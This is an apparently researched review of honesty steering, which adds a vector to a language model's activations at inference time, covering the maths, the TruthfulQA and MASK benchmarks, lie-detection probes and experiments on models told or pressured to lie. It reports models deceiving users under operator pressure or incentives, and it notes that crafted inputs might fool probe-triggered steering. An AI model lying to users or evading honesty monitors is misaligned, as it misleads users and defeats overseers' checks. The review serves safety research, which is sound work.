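# Honesty steering at inference time as a deployment safeguard, and its side effects

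## What honesty steering is and how it would protect a deployed model

Honesty steering is a technique for making a large language model less likely to state what it believes to be false. It changes the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word, while the model is writing an answer. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, the parameters set by training. Researchers have proposed it as a safeguard for models in public use because a model can give a false answer even when it has learned the right one. An operator's instructions may push it to do so, the user may seem to want a particular reply, or a later round of training may have taught it to conceal something. Most of the experiments so far use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

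### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer computes an update from the lists of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's list, a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate lists are called activations, and whoever runs the model can edit them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a way to do this with a single pair of prompts, one expressing a property such as love and the other its opposite. The method subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's and adds the difference to the model's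 activations while it writes.

One pair gives a noisy difference, since any two prompts differ in more ways than the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Applied to honesty, the recipe goes like this. Collect honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer. Average the honest ones, average the dishonest ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector, v. During generation, add a multiple of it to the activation h at that layer:

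h′ = h + αv

The steering strength α is a number that the operator picks. A negative α pushes the model towards dishonesty.

Suppose each activation in a model had only two numbers. Honest answers average (3, 1) and dishonest answers average (1, 1), so v = (2, 0). With α = 1, a token at (0.5, 2) moves to (2.5, 2). Its first number is now near the honest average, and its second is unchanged because honest and dishonest answers have the same average there. With α = 2, the token would move to (4.5, 2), and its first number would be well past the honest average. Steering moves a token that is already at the honest average just as far, so with α = 1 a token at (3, 1) moves to (5, 1).

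That last case matters for deployment because the formula doesn't test whether a token needs correcting. Uniform steering, which adds the same vector at the same strength to every token, therefore shifts honest text along with dishonest text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scale their vector as in the example, so that α = 1 covers exactly the gap between the two averages. They attribute much of the harm that uniform steering does to a model's other abilities to its steering every token, and they also test methods that steer only the tokens whose activations look dishonest.

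Developers must choose which tokens to read activations from, which layer to use and how strongly to steer. Panickssery and colleagues read the activations at the letter, A or B, that ends a multiple-choice answer. Herbster and colleagues average them over every token of free-text answers. Those answers come from 50 scenarios in which the model plays an agent that made a mistake in an earlier session and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The best layer is near layer 26 of 80 on Llama-3.3-70B and near layer 32 of 64 on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, so each new model needs its own search. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger steering multipliers made the text worse, as judged by human readers and GPT-4, so they limited the range.

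An operating point is a fixed choice of layer, strength and token positions. Herbster and colleagues chose theirs to give the highest honesty score while keeping at least 90% of the normal model's coherence. Any finding about honesty steering applies to the operating point tested, and success at one strength is little evidence about side effects at another. A hard enough push in almost any direction might change a model's answers, so as a check, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

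The method is fiddly, but it is attractive because it needs little computation. Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on a single graphics processor, and using it takes one addition per steered token.

### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. In the paper's example, a system reports either "It's a bird" or "It's a plane". Looking at the object is enough to check whether the report is truthful, but checking whether it is honest requires finding out what the system took the object to be.

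*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early study of honesty inside language models, divides untruthful answers into capability failures, where the model's belief is wrong, and lies, where its statement departs from its belief. For example, a model that picked up the false idea from its training text that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and repeats it, is untruthful but honest. It would be dishonest if it had the correct reason for a product recall and gave customers a different one. Honesty steering addresses only lies. At best, it makes a model's statements match its beliefs, so a model with the wrong belief about knuckles would still repeat it, perhaps with more conviction.

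Calibration is a separate property that measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 60% confidence, about sixty of them should be correct. A calibrated model is not necessarily candid, because, as *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out, the 60% may be in a probability distribution that the user never sees, while the answer is stated as plain fact.

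Measurements also show that a model can do well on one of these properties without doing well on another. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores fourteen models separately on how often they hold back from answering, how often they avoid a confident falsehood, and how well calibrated their substantive answers are. Claude-4.5-Haiku holds back the most but is only middling on calibration, while GPT-5.4-mini has the second-lowest rate of holding back and the second-best calibration. A vector that improves one of these scores could therefore leave another unchanged or make it worse, and a single "honesty" score would not show this.

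Of the three, honesty is the hardest to check, because it requires some account of what a model believes. Evans and colleagues proposed truthfulness as the public standard for AI partly for this reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Experimenters use a proxy for belief, which is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a false one. This definition is workable, and most measurements of lying depend on it.

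### How TruthfulQA and MASK keep score

Two benchmarks come up again and again in this research, and they measure different things.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, written to invite popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model of the time answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model that replied "No comment" or "I don't know" to every question would score 100%. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so well over half of its truthful answers were uninformative. The human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

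A steering vector that only made a model vaguer would raise its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, so that score should always be reported with the informativeness score. A deeper limitation is that TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, not with the model's beliefs. When a steered model scores higher, the vector may have stopped the model from stating things it believed to be false, or it may have made the model more cautious about everything.

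*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes. Each of its 1,500 items contains a proposition with a value to fill in (such as the US poverty rate in 2020), the correct value, neutral questions about the proposition, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false. To establish its belief, the model answers the same neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers conflict, the item counts as "no belief". The model receives the pressure prompt in a separate conversation. A second language model extracts the value that the tested model commits to in each reply, and a program compares the value given under pressure with the belief. If they contradict each other, the reply counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score records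 whether the belief was correct.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MASK. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, assigns the model to represent a well-known family and manage its public image. The model says yes when asked directly whether one of the sons was convicted and imprisoned in 2021. But when a local man who has heard rumours asks, it says the charges were dropped and no conviction exists.

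A model under pressure can also evade a question by refusing, changing the subject, or using phrases like "some people say". MASK classes these replies as evasive, not as lies, and its headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a high score does not mean that a model usually told the truth. In the main results that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lie rate, 26.6%, which gives an honesty score of about 73%. But none of the models they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither lied nor told the truth on at least 27% of the items.

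Now imagine steering a model that lies on 40 items out of 100, answers honestly on 40 and dodges 20. If the vector turns half of the lies into dodges and does nothing else, the score climbs from 60 to 80, and users have not received a single additional honest answer. For some purposes that is still an improvement, since a dodge at least plants no false belief. But a customer who asks why a medicine was recalled needs the reason, and MASK by design does not measure deception by omission. (The test scenarios of Herbster and colleagues do: each one lists what the model must disclose, and leaving it out counts as dishonesty.)

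The labels are also uncertain. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic pipeline's 86.4% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two methods may not mean much. Role-play is harder to label. If a system prompt casts the model as a drug company's spokesman and tells it to talk about a packaging defect, the model could be lying when it blames the packaging, or it could be playing a character. Hopkins and colleagues treat their labels for such cases as less reliable. A vector that stopped this behaviour would score well on the benchmark but might make the model less useful to novelists.

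### Always on, on demand, or only before release

One reason to steer a model rather than rely on training it to be honest is theoretical. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. They consider a model that answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall against instruments and reward the correct ones, but they have no measurement of sunshine. A model trained on the checkable questions may learn to report what it believes, or it may learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as true, and the two look identical in training.

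This is a good reason to look inside models, but it is far from showing that steering works. The contrast pairs used to compute a steering vector also come from cases where the developer can tell the honest answer from the dishonest one. The resulting direction could therefore represent "what an evaluator would accept" instead of honesty, and averaging over the pairs does not rule this out.

Herbster and colleagues argue for steering on practical grounds. Filters on prompts and responses can miss a problem that arose during training, and training-time defences require developers to anticipate the threat. But dishonesty from any source has to pass through the model's activations before it appears in the output, so a correction applied there doesn't require knowing the source.

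In November 2025 Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which states the case for deployment as a thought experiment. Suppose developers had a "truth serum" that made a model honest to the best of its own knowledge. They could then release the honest version in place of the original. The post also names what might spoil this: the serum could cost the model some of its capability, or make it refuse harmless role-play. (In the experiments themselves, fine-tuning and honesty prompts did better than steering.)

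If the steering vector stays on for every answer, the safeguard needs no detector that a model could fool. But the side effects then reach every user, including the great majority whose conversations involved no lie. The blog post *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports about 40% confidence that its token-selective methods can run always-on without fresh calibration for each deployment.

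Conditional steering applies the vector only when a detector flags an input or a token. The detector might be a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or a language model that reads the conversation. In a hypothetical case where 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers would trigger steering on 8 lies and 99 honest answers. Blocking that many honest answers would be intolerable, but steering them only makes them somewhat worse, and the other 891 honest answers are unchanged.

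The system would not correct lies that the detector misses. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise their own lies and measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random truthful answer (0.5 is guessing). AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Much larger models did far better without fine-tuning, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. These detectors judge a finished transcript, though, so the system would have to discard the flagged answer and generate a new one with steering on.

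Steering can also be used only for auditing, not in the deployed product. Before release, an investigator questions the model with the vector switched on and looks for things it would otherwise conceal. If steering makes the model write clumsily or refuse to role-play, customers aren't affected. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* puts about 90% confidence in this use.

The evidence is mixed, however. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, then had an AI investigator try to identify the hidden behaviours. Giving the investigator an honesty vector, added to all tokens at layer 40, lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Herbster and colleagues later did much better on some of the same models with a different vector, so the failure may be specific to that vector and layer.

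All these uses require access to the model's internals. The company that runs a model can steer it, and so can anyone who hosts an open-weight model, but a business that pays for access to a closed model through an online interface cannot.

### What a safeguard has to show

A steered model should lie less and give honest answers instead, at least where the user needs one. Steering also has to work on lies unlike those used to build the steering vector, because a developer cannot collect examples of every kind of deception in advance.

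Side effects have to stay small at the same steering settings that produced the gain in honesty. Measuring honesty at a high strength and general ability at a low one doesn't show that they do. Evaluations need to check knowledge and reasoning, coherence over many turns, calibration, and false refusals, in which the model declines harmless requests.

Honesty steering must also withstand deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that it should refuse, and an honesty vector could accidentally make such prompts more effective. An attacker might also target the safeguard itself. If a test on the model's activations decides when to steer, a carefully written input might produce activations that the test classifies as honest even though the answer is false. The papers on selective methods list this as an open question.

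Finally, steering has to work better than the alternatives, some of which take very little effort. When Ren and colleagues prepended a short instruction to be honest, the MASK score of Llama-2-7B rose by 12.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning takes more compute at the start but adds none to each answer. Output monitoring checks answers or activations for dishonesty and flags them without changing the text, so it cannot damage it. The case for steering is clearest when a hostile operator or user controls the prompt, because they can countermand an honesty instruction with another line. They cannot do the same to the steering vector, which is not in the text, although a sufficiently insistent prompt may still outweigh it.

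## Whether honesty is a single direction inside the model

Honesty steering assumes that a model's activations contain a direction for honesty, so that moving an activation along it makes the answer more honest. This assumption is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, how far an activation lies along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

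*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers it reviews assume the hypothesis without testing it. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported. But it offers little reassurance to anyone steering for honesty, because evidence about one feature in one model doesn't carry over to another feature or a later model.

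A linear probe may be able to measure a single concept even when a steering vector can't change it. Much of the evidence for truth and honesty directions comes from probes, but honesty steering needs the vector to work. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems connecting probing and steering cover only a model's final layer, and Herbster and colleagues steer well before that layer.

Finding a linear direction also depends on probing for the concept the model actually uses. The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for white versus black stones were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation, but probes for the player's own stones versus the opponent's reached 99% accuracy. Honesty may be similar. A model might organise its activations around whether a statement is true or around what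 the prompt calls for, and these differ when the prompt calls for a lie.

Defenders of steering can reply that they don't need the full hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that approximate or local linearity is enough, as long as adding a vector at some point in the model has predictable effects. This seems right, but experiments then have to show for which inputs and steering strengths the effects are predictable. One easy check is how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agree in direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the more closely they agree, the better the averaged vector steers.

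### Why steering honesty moves other things

Even if honesty were a perfectly clean direction, pushing along it would have side effects. Some come from overlap with other features. Suppose a later layer reads how formal the text is along a direction u of length 1. The reading is the dot product u·h, and after steering it becomes

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

Steering changes the formality reading by α(u·v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. If v has length 4 and the cosine of the angle between u and v is 0.1, u·v = 0.4, and steering with α = 2 moves the reading by 0.8. Uniform steering applies this shift to every token.

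A model can't avoid the problem by keeping all its features perpendicular, because it has too few dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a minimal example in which three independent concepts share two dimensions, so changing one inevitably changes others. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 has 2,304 numbers per activation, so at most 2,304 directions can be mutually perpendicular, and the model probably represents many more concepts than that. Most accidental overlaps are tiny, since two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Larger overlaps probably come from the data. If the honest answers used to build the vector are also blunter or more apologetic than the dishonest ones, averaging keeps those differences in v.

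The other source of side effects is normalisation. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale the activation to a fixed length before each block of computation, as *Angular Steering* (2025) describes. Suppose the activation h has length 10, and the push αv is perpendicular to it and also has length 10. Their sum has length √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. Rescaling then shrinks every component perpendicular to the push to about 71% (10/14.1) of its usual size before it reaches the next block. This weakens the signal for the topic, the grammar and the user's question, even if the developer chose the direction well.

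If the push is r times as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, the share that remains is 1/√(1 + r²). That is 97% for a push a quarter as long as the activation, 89% for one half as long and only 45% for one twice as long. Gentle steering therefore costs very little here, and the cost climbs quickly once the push is comparable to the activation itself. (When the push is not perpendicular to h, the factor is the length of h divided by the length of h + αv, which can come out higher or lower.)

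*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares plain addition with variants that restore the activation's original length. Restoring the length doesn't recover the missing 29%, because the next block would have rescaled the activation anyway. It might still help in later layers, which would then add their updates to a running total of normal size instead of an inflated one.

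These formulas predict side effects, but not how much they matter. A small shift in formality is harmless, and a model may tolerate a good deal of fading before its answers get worse, so capability audits have to measure the losses directly.

### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

A probe that identifies dishonest answers shows that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes them. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction may have no effect if later layers don't use that information to predict the next word.

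*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared two behaviours of the small Gemma 2 model. When asked for JSON data, the model always wrapped it in code-formatting marks. One direction separated wrapped from clean output, and adding that same direction at layers 20–25 removed the marks every time.

Results differed for questions about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe could tell invented entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding a direction computed by averaging and subtracting, the usual method for making an honesty vector, made the model fabricate more. A second detector, derived from the model's output vocabulary, cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. It lay at about 83° to the direction associated with refusing to answer. The two detectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, although both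 detected invented entities almost perfectly. Galeone and colleagues found that such angles don't predict which behaviours a vector can steer.

Steering failed most completely in *Detection Without Correction*, by Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026). They took seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, trained probes on the models' right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, and steered along the resulting directions at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

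This is weaker evidence against honesty steering than it looks. Many of the errors were presumably gaps in knowledge, and an honesty vector can't supply a fact the model never learned. The probes were mediocre, with a best AUROC of 0.73, and the main experiment steered only one token position at one layer. The exact zero is also a bit odd, because it held even when the models sampled their answers with some randomness, which by itself usually turns a few wrong answers into right ones.

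An experiment on role-play is closer to the case that matters, because the models mostly do have the right answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the truth probes' readings on these statements shifted towards "true". Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%, whereas it should have undone most of the effect if the answers depended on what the probes measure.

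Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect, less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The result also doesn't establish whether steering would work. Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for producing the answer, while steering requires only that pushing along it be enough to change the answer, and a model could produce the same falsehood in several ways. The result bears more directly on conditional steering. A truth probe that drifts towards "true" when the model adopts a character would be a poor trigger, since it would fail to activate steering just when the model started saying false things.

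*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait has different vectors under different personas. A steering vector taken from the default assistant may therefore work less well once an operator's prompt assigns the model a different persona.

Probes can also easily achieve near-perfect detection without detecting honesty. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes told the copies' activations apart almost without error (AUROC above 0.9997), but on reworded versions of the same questions they scored between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing. Probes could also tell apart two copies whose training data had nothing to do with honesty, so fine-tuning of any kind leaves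 a detectable mark.

Zolfaghari then steered the honest copies with pushes one and two times as long as the average activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of incorrect answers rose from 53% to 80% with a push towards dishonesty, but it also rose to 78% with a push of one activation length towards honesty. Much of the sampled text had collapsed into endlessly repeated tokens, which is unsurprising given the normalisation arithmetic for pushes of that length. Because the pushes were large enough to break the model, the experiment can't show whether the direction controls honesty. Its measurements of geometry are more informative. In the two Gemma models, the activations spread over dozens or hundreds of dimensions at every layer, whereas in Llama and Qwen they collapsed to nearly one at some layers. These measurements describe the activations as a whole, not honesty in isolation, but they are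 a reason not to assume that an honesty vector has the same shape in every model family.

The gap between detection and control also appears in a larger model, with actual deception. On Llama-3.1-70B, Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got the best steering vectors from the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. A probe at that token predicted whether the model would deceive of its own accord with only 53% accuracy, where 50% is guessing, while a probe on the answer tokens reached 93%. A developer who chose the token position by probe accuracy would have missed the best position for steering.

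### One vector, four tasks

Under the linear hypothesis, a bigger multiple of a vector should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should mean both concepts together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both predictions in common language models. Hewitt used gradient descent, which adjusts a vector's numbers little by little until it has the desired effect, to find a single vector that steers for four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which the vector steers for that task alone. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steer for separate tasks on their own but for an unrelated third task when added together.

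One objection is that these vectors are contrived, since an optimiser searched for them, whereas an honesty vector is usually a difference of averages. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that an ordinary honesty vector has a different kind of effect when a developer doubles its strength. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers some reassurance about low strengths, as it found roughly linear effects between −1 and 1, which tapered off beyond that range.

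Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives another reason not to trust a vector's label. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in the small Gemma 2 model. The feature matching the intended concept was almost never among a vector's top 20. This doesn't prove that the vectors miss their concepts, because sparse autoencoders are imperfect, but a vector may change behaviour as intended without using the model's own version of the concept.

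This strengthens the case for testing each value of α separately. Good results at α = 1 and α = 2 don't guarantee good results at 1.5, and α = 3 may have different effects, not just stronger ones. It is sensible to sweep α in small steps and use the smallest value that gives the needed gain in honesty. If a second vector, such as one for politeness, will be active at the same time, the two should be tested together.

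One selective steering method that Herbster and colleagues use pushes each token in proportion to how far it lies on the dishonest side of a boundary, so a single setting of α produces pushes of different sizes. The tests would have to cover the range of sizes that occurs in real conversations.

The steering strength α is also not comparable between studies. For Herbster and colleagues, α = 1 means adding the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations. For Luikham, it means adding a vector of standard length at each of 14 layers, and for Zolfaghari, it means adding a vector as long as the activation itself. Reporting the added vector's length relative to the activation would make the numbers comparable and show how much of the other information in the activation the next block loses.

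### Honesty or disobedience

Researchers often build honesty vectors by telling a model to lie, as Herbster and colleagues did. The difference between the model's activations when lying and when honest therefore captures everything that follows from the instruction, including the fact that the model received it. A serious objection is that the vector may encode obedience to the word "lie". If so, steering with it would counteract an instruction to deceive but do nothing about a model that deceives unprompted, which is the case a safeguard most needs to handle.

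Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out a closely related problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be reading either. With a rival they are opposites. For a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable. (It also had about twice as many training examples.)

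Instruction pairs have a similar flaw. If every dishonest example comes with an instruction to deceive and no honest example does, averaging over more pairs can't separate the deceit from the effect of the instruction.

Two other findings fit the objection. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed, and the choice of training data only 2.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that probes detect the intent to deceive, but probes that detected the instruction would produce the same pattern. And models lie differently under orders. In one low-trust setting of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9% of the time when lying was merely useful and 88% when instructed to. Across the models tested, the lies they chose for themselves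 drew on a narrower set of tactics, with less omission and coercion. (The instructed prompts also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the order to lie wasn't the only difference.)

A direct test is to apply a vector built from instructed lying to prompts where nobody has asked for a lie. Luikham did this with Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contains a scenario and a relevant fact, which a user then asks about. Some prompts instruct the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit, while others only give it an incentive to deceive. A second language model scores the answers for deception from 0 to 100. Subtracting the instructed-deception vectors lowered the average omission score in the incentive-only scenarios from 49.7 to 17.4, and the fabrication score from 6.2 to 1.3.

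Fabrication was rare in those scenarios, so Luikham also looked at only the ones where the model had fabricated. The vector brought 97% of them below the threshold for deception, compared with 35% for random vectors of the same strength. That gap is large, even though the number of scenarios was small and almost any disturbance would have produced part of the effect.

The objection therefore fails in its pure form, at least for this model, because a vector that encoded only obedience to an order to lie would have had nothing to act on. Herbster and colleagues built their vector entirely from instructed pairs, and it also reduced deception in a game and in fine-tuned models.

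The evidence does support a weaker claim, that the vectors for instructed and spontaneous deception partly overlap. When Luikham built them from the tokens of the answers, their cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. But at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of either vector's squared length lies along the other, and much of the rest could reflect the instruction. Vectors built from the last token of the prompt, which steered best, were almost perpendicular across the two settings (cosines of 0.05 and 0.01), yet both kinds suppressed spontaneous deception. This is hard to reconcile with a single honesty direction, and easier to explain if several directions can each make this model more forthcoming.

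Some of these vectors may make the model more truthful without acting on honesty. In every one of these scenarios, the relevant fact was in the prompt, so a vector that encouraged the model to repeat the prompt's contents would look exactly like an honesty vector. Such a vector might not reduce lies about facts the model knows only from training.

If part of the vector encodes "disregard what the operator told you", then according to the overlap formula, steering should also make the model less likely to follow legitimate instructions, such as keeping a password secret or staying in character. Developers could reduce this side effect by building vectors from data that includes honest answers from a model told to deceive and deceptive answers from a model told to be truthful. If orders to lie are equally common among the honest and deceptive examples, their average contribution should largely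 cancel when one set is subtracted from the other.

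## Experiments on models told or pressured to lie

Researchers can measure whether adding an honesty vector makes a model lie less without knowing what the vector represents inside the model. Most have done this by ordering open-weight models to lie, or by putting them in situations that reward lying. The reported gains have grown since 2023, but the benchmarks and the ways of applying the vector have also changed, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

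### First results on TruthfulQA and MASK

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) starts from a finding about LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. Probes on its activations could sort true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions itself. The activations seemed to contain the right answer more often than the model wrote it. The real gap is probably smaller, because a true-or-false probe can reach 50% by guessing, while written answers have no such floor.

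Their method works on attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues paired the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled examples. They recorded every head's activations at the last token of each example and trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. They then chose the K heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model wrote its answer, changed the output x of each one:

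x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. With α = 5, each chosen head's activations shift by five of their own standard deviations, so the shift is comparable for heads with large and small activations. The other heads keep their normal outputs, which makes the change less invasive than shifting the whole residual stream.

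Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. As the steering strength α increased, the answers became more truthful but less helpful, so Li and colleagues used the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores as their main measure. They left the choice of α to the user.

This was an important demonstration, but TruthfulQA scores are only indirect evidence about lying. The directions also came from TruthfulQA, and the improvement was smaller on three benchmarks with different kinds of questions. The later experiments on detection and control found that a head with an accurate probe does not necessarily control the answer.

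MASK made it possible to count lies directly, and Ren and colleagues used it to test Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), a method related to steering. LoRRA computes an honesty vector v from honest and dishonest versions of the same prompts. It then trains small add-on weights to bring the model's activations as close as possible to h + αv, the values they would have if v were added during generation. This steers the model permanently, so LoRRA is closer to fine-tuning than to a switch that an operator can turn off.

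The gains were moderate. LoRRA raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points and that of Llama-2-13B by 13.1. The short honesty instruction raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points, so it worked better on the smaller model and LoRRA worked better on the larger one. With either method, the models still lied often.

### Spreading the push over many layers

Most early steering methods act on a single layer or apply the same strength across many. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tried steering most strongly in the middle layers and gradually less towards the first and last layers.

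They gave a model pairs of prompts telling it to act as if it were honest or dishonest, and subtracted the activations at the last token of each pair. For each layer, they then took the direction along which these differences vary most as the steering vector. The strength at layer ℓ follows a bell curve, or Gaussian:

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The curve is centred on layer μ, and σ is now its width in layers. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, layers 8 and 24 get 14%, and layers 4 and 28 get about 1%.

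Góral and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MASK. The table gives their honesty scores in percent.

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
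| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The Gaussian schedule had the best score on six of the seven models. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as five, but its own scores show six.) The exception was Mistral 7B, where single-layer steering did better than anything else in the table. On the Qwen models, single-layer steering did not help or made results worse, even after a search for the best layer and strength. The gains from the Gaussian schedule depended more on model family than on size. They were 14 to 17 points for Llama and Mistral but only about 7 for Qwen.

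To test whether the bell-curve (Gaussian) schedule did better simply because it added more steering in total, Góral and colleagues kept the total strength fixed on two models and changed only how they divided it among the layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, an equal share for every layer scored 24.3, a random division scored 27.6, and the Gaussian schedule scored 38.0. Putting all the steering into a band of neighbouring layers around the best single layer scored 11.9, well below the unsteered model's 20.8. The order was similar on Qwen 2.5 7B, but the spread was much narrower, from 23.9 for the band to 33.9 for the Gaussian schedule.

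So how the steering is divided among layers matters, at least on these two models. The band may have done badly because the steering was too strong, rather than because the layers were badly chosen, since a total strength that is tolerable when spread across a whole model can be far too much for a few neighbouring layers. That would fit the normalisation arithmetic, in which adding a vector comparable in length to the activation drowns out other information.

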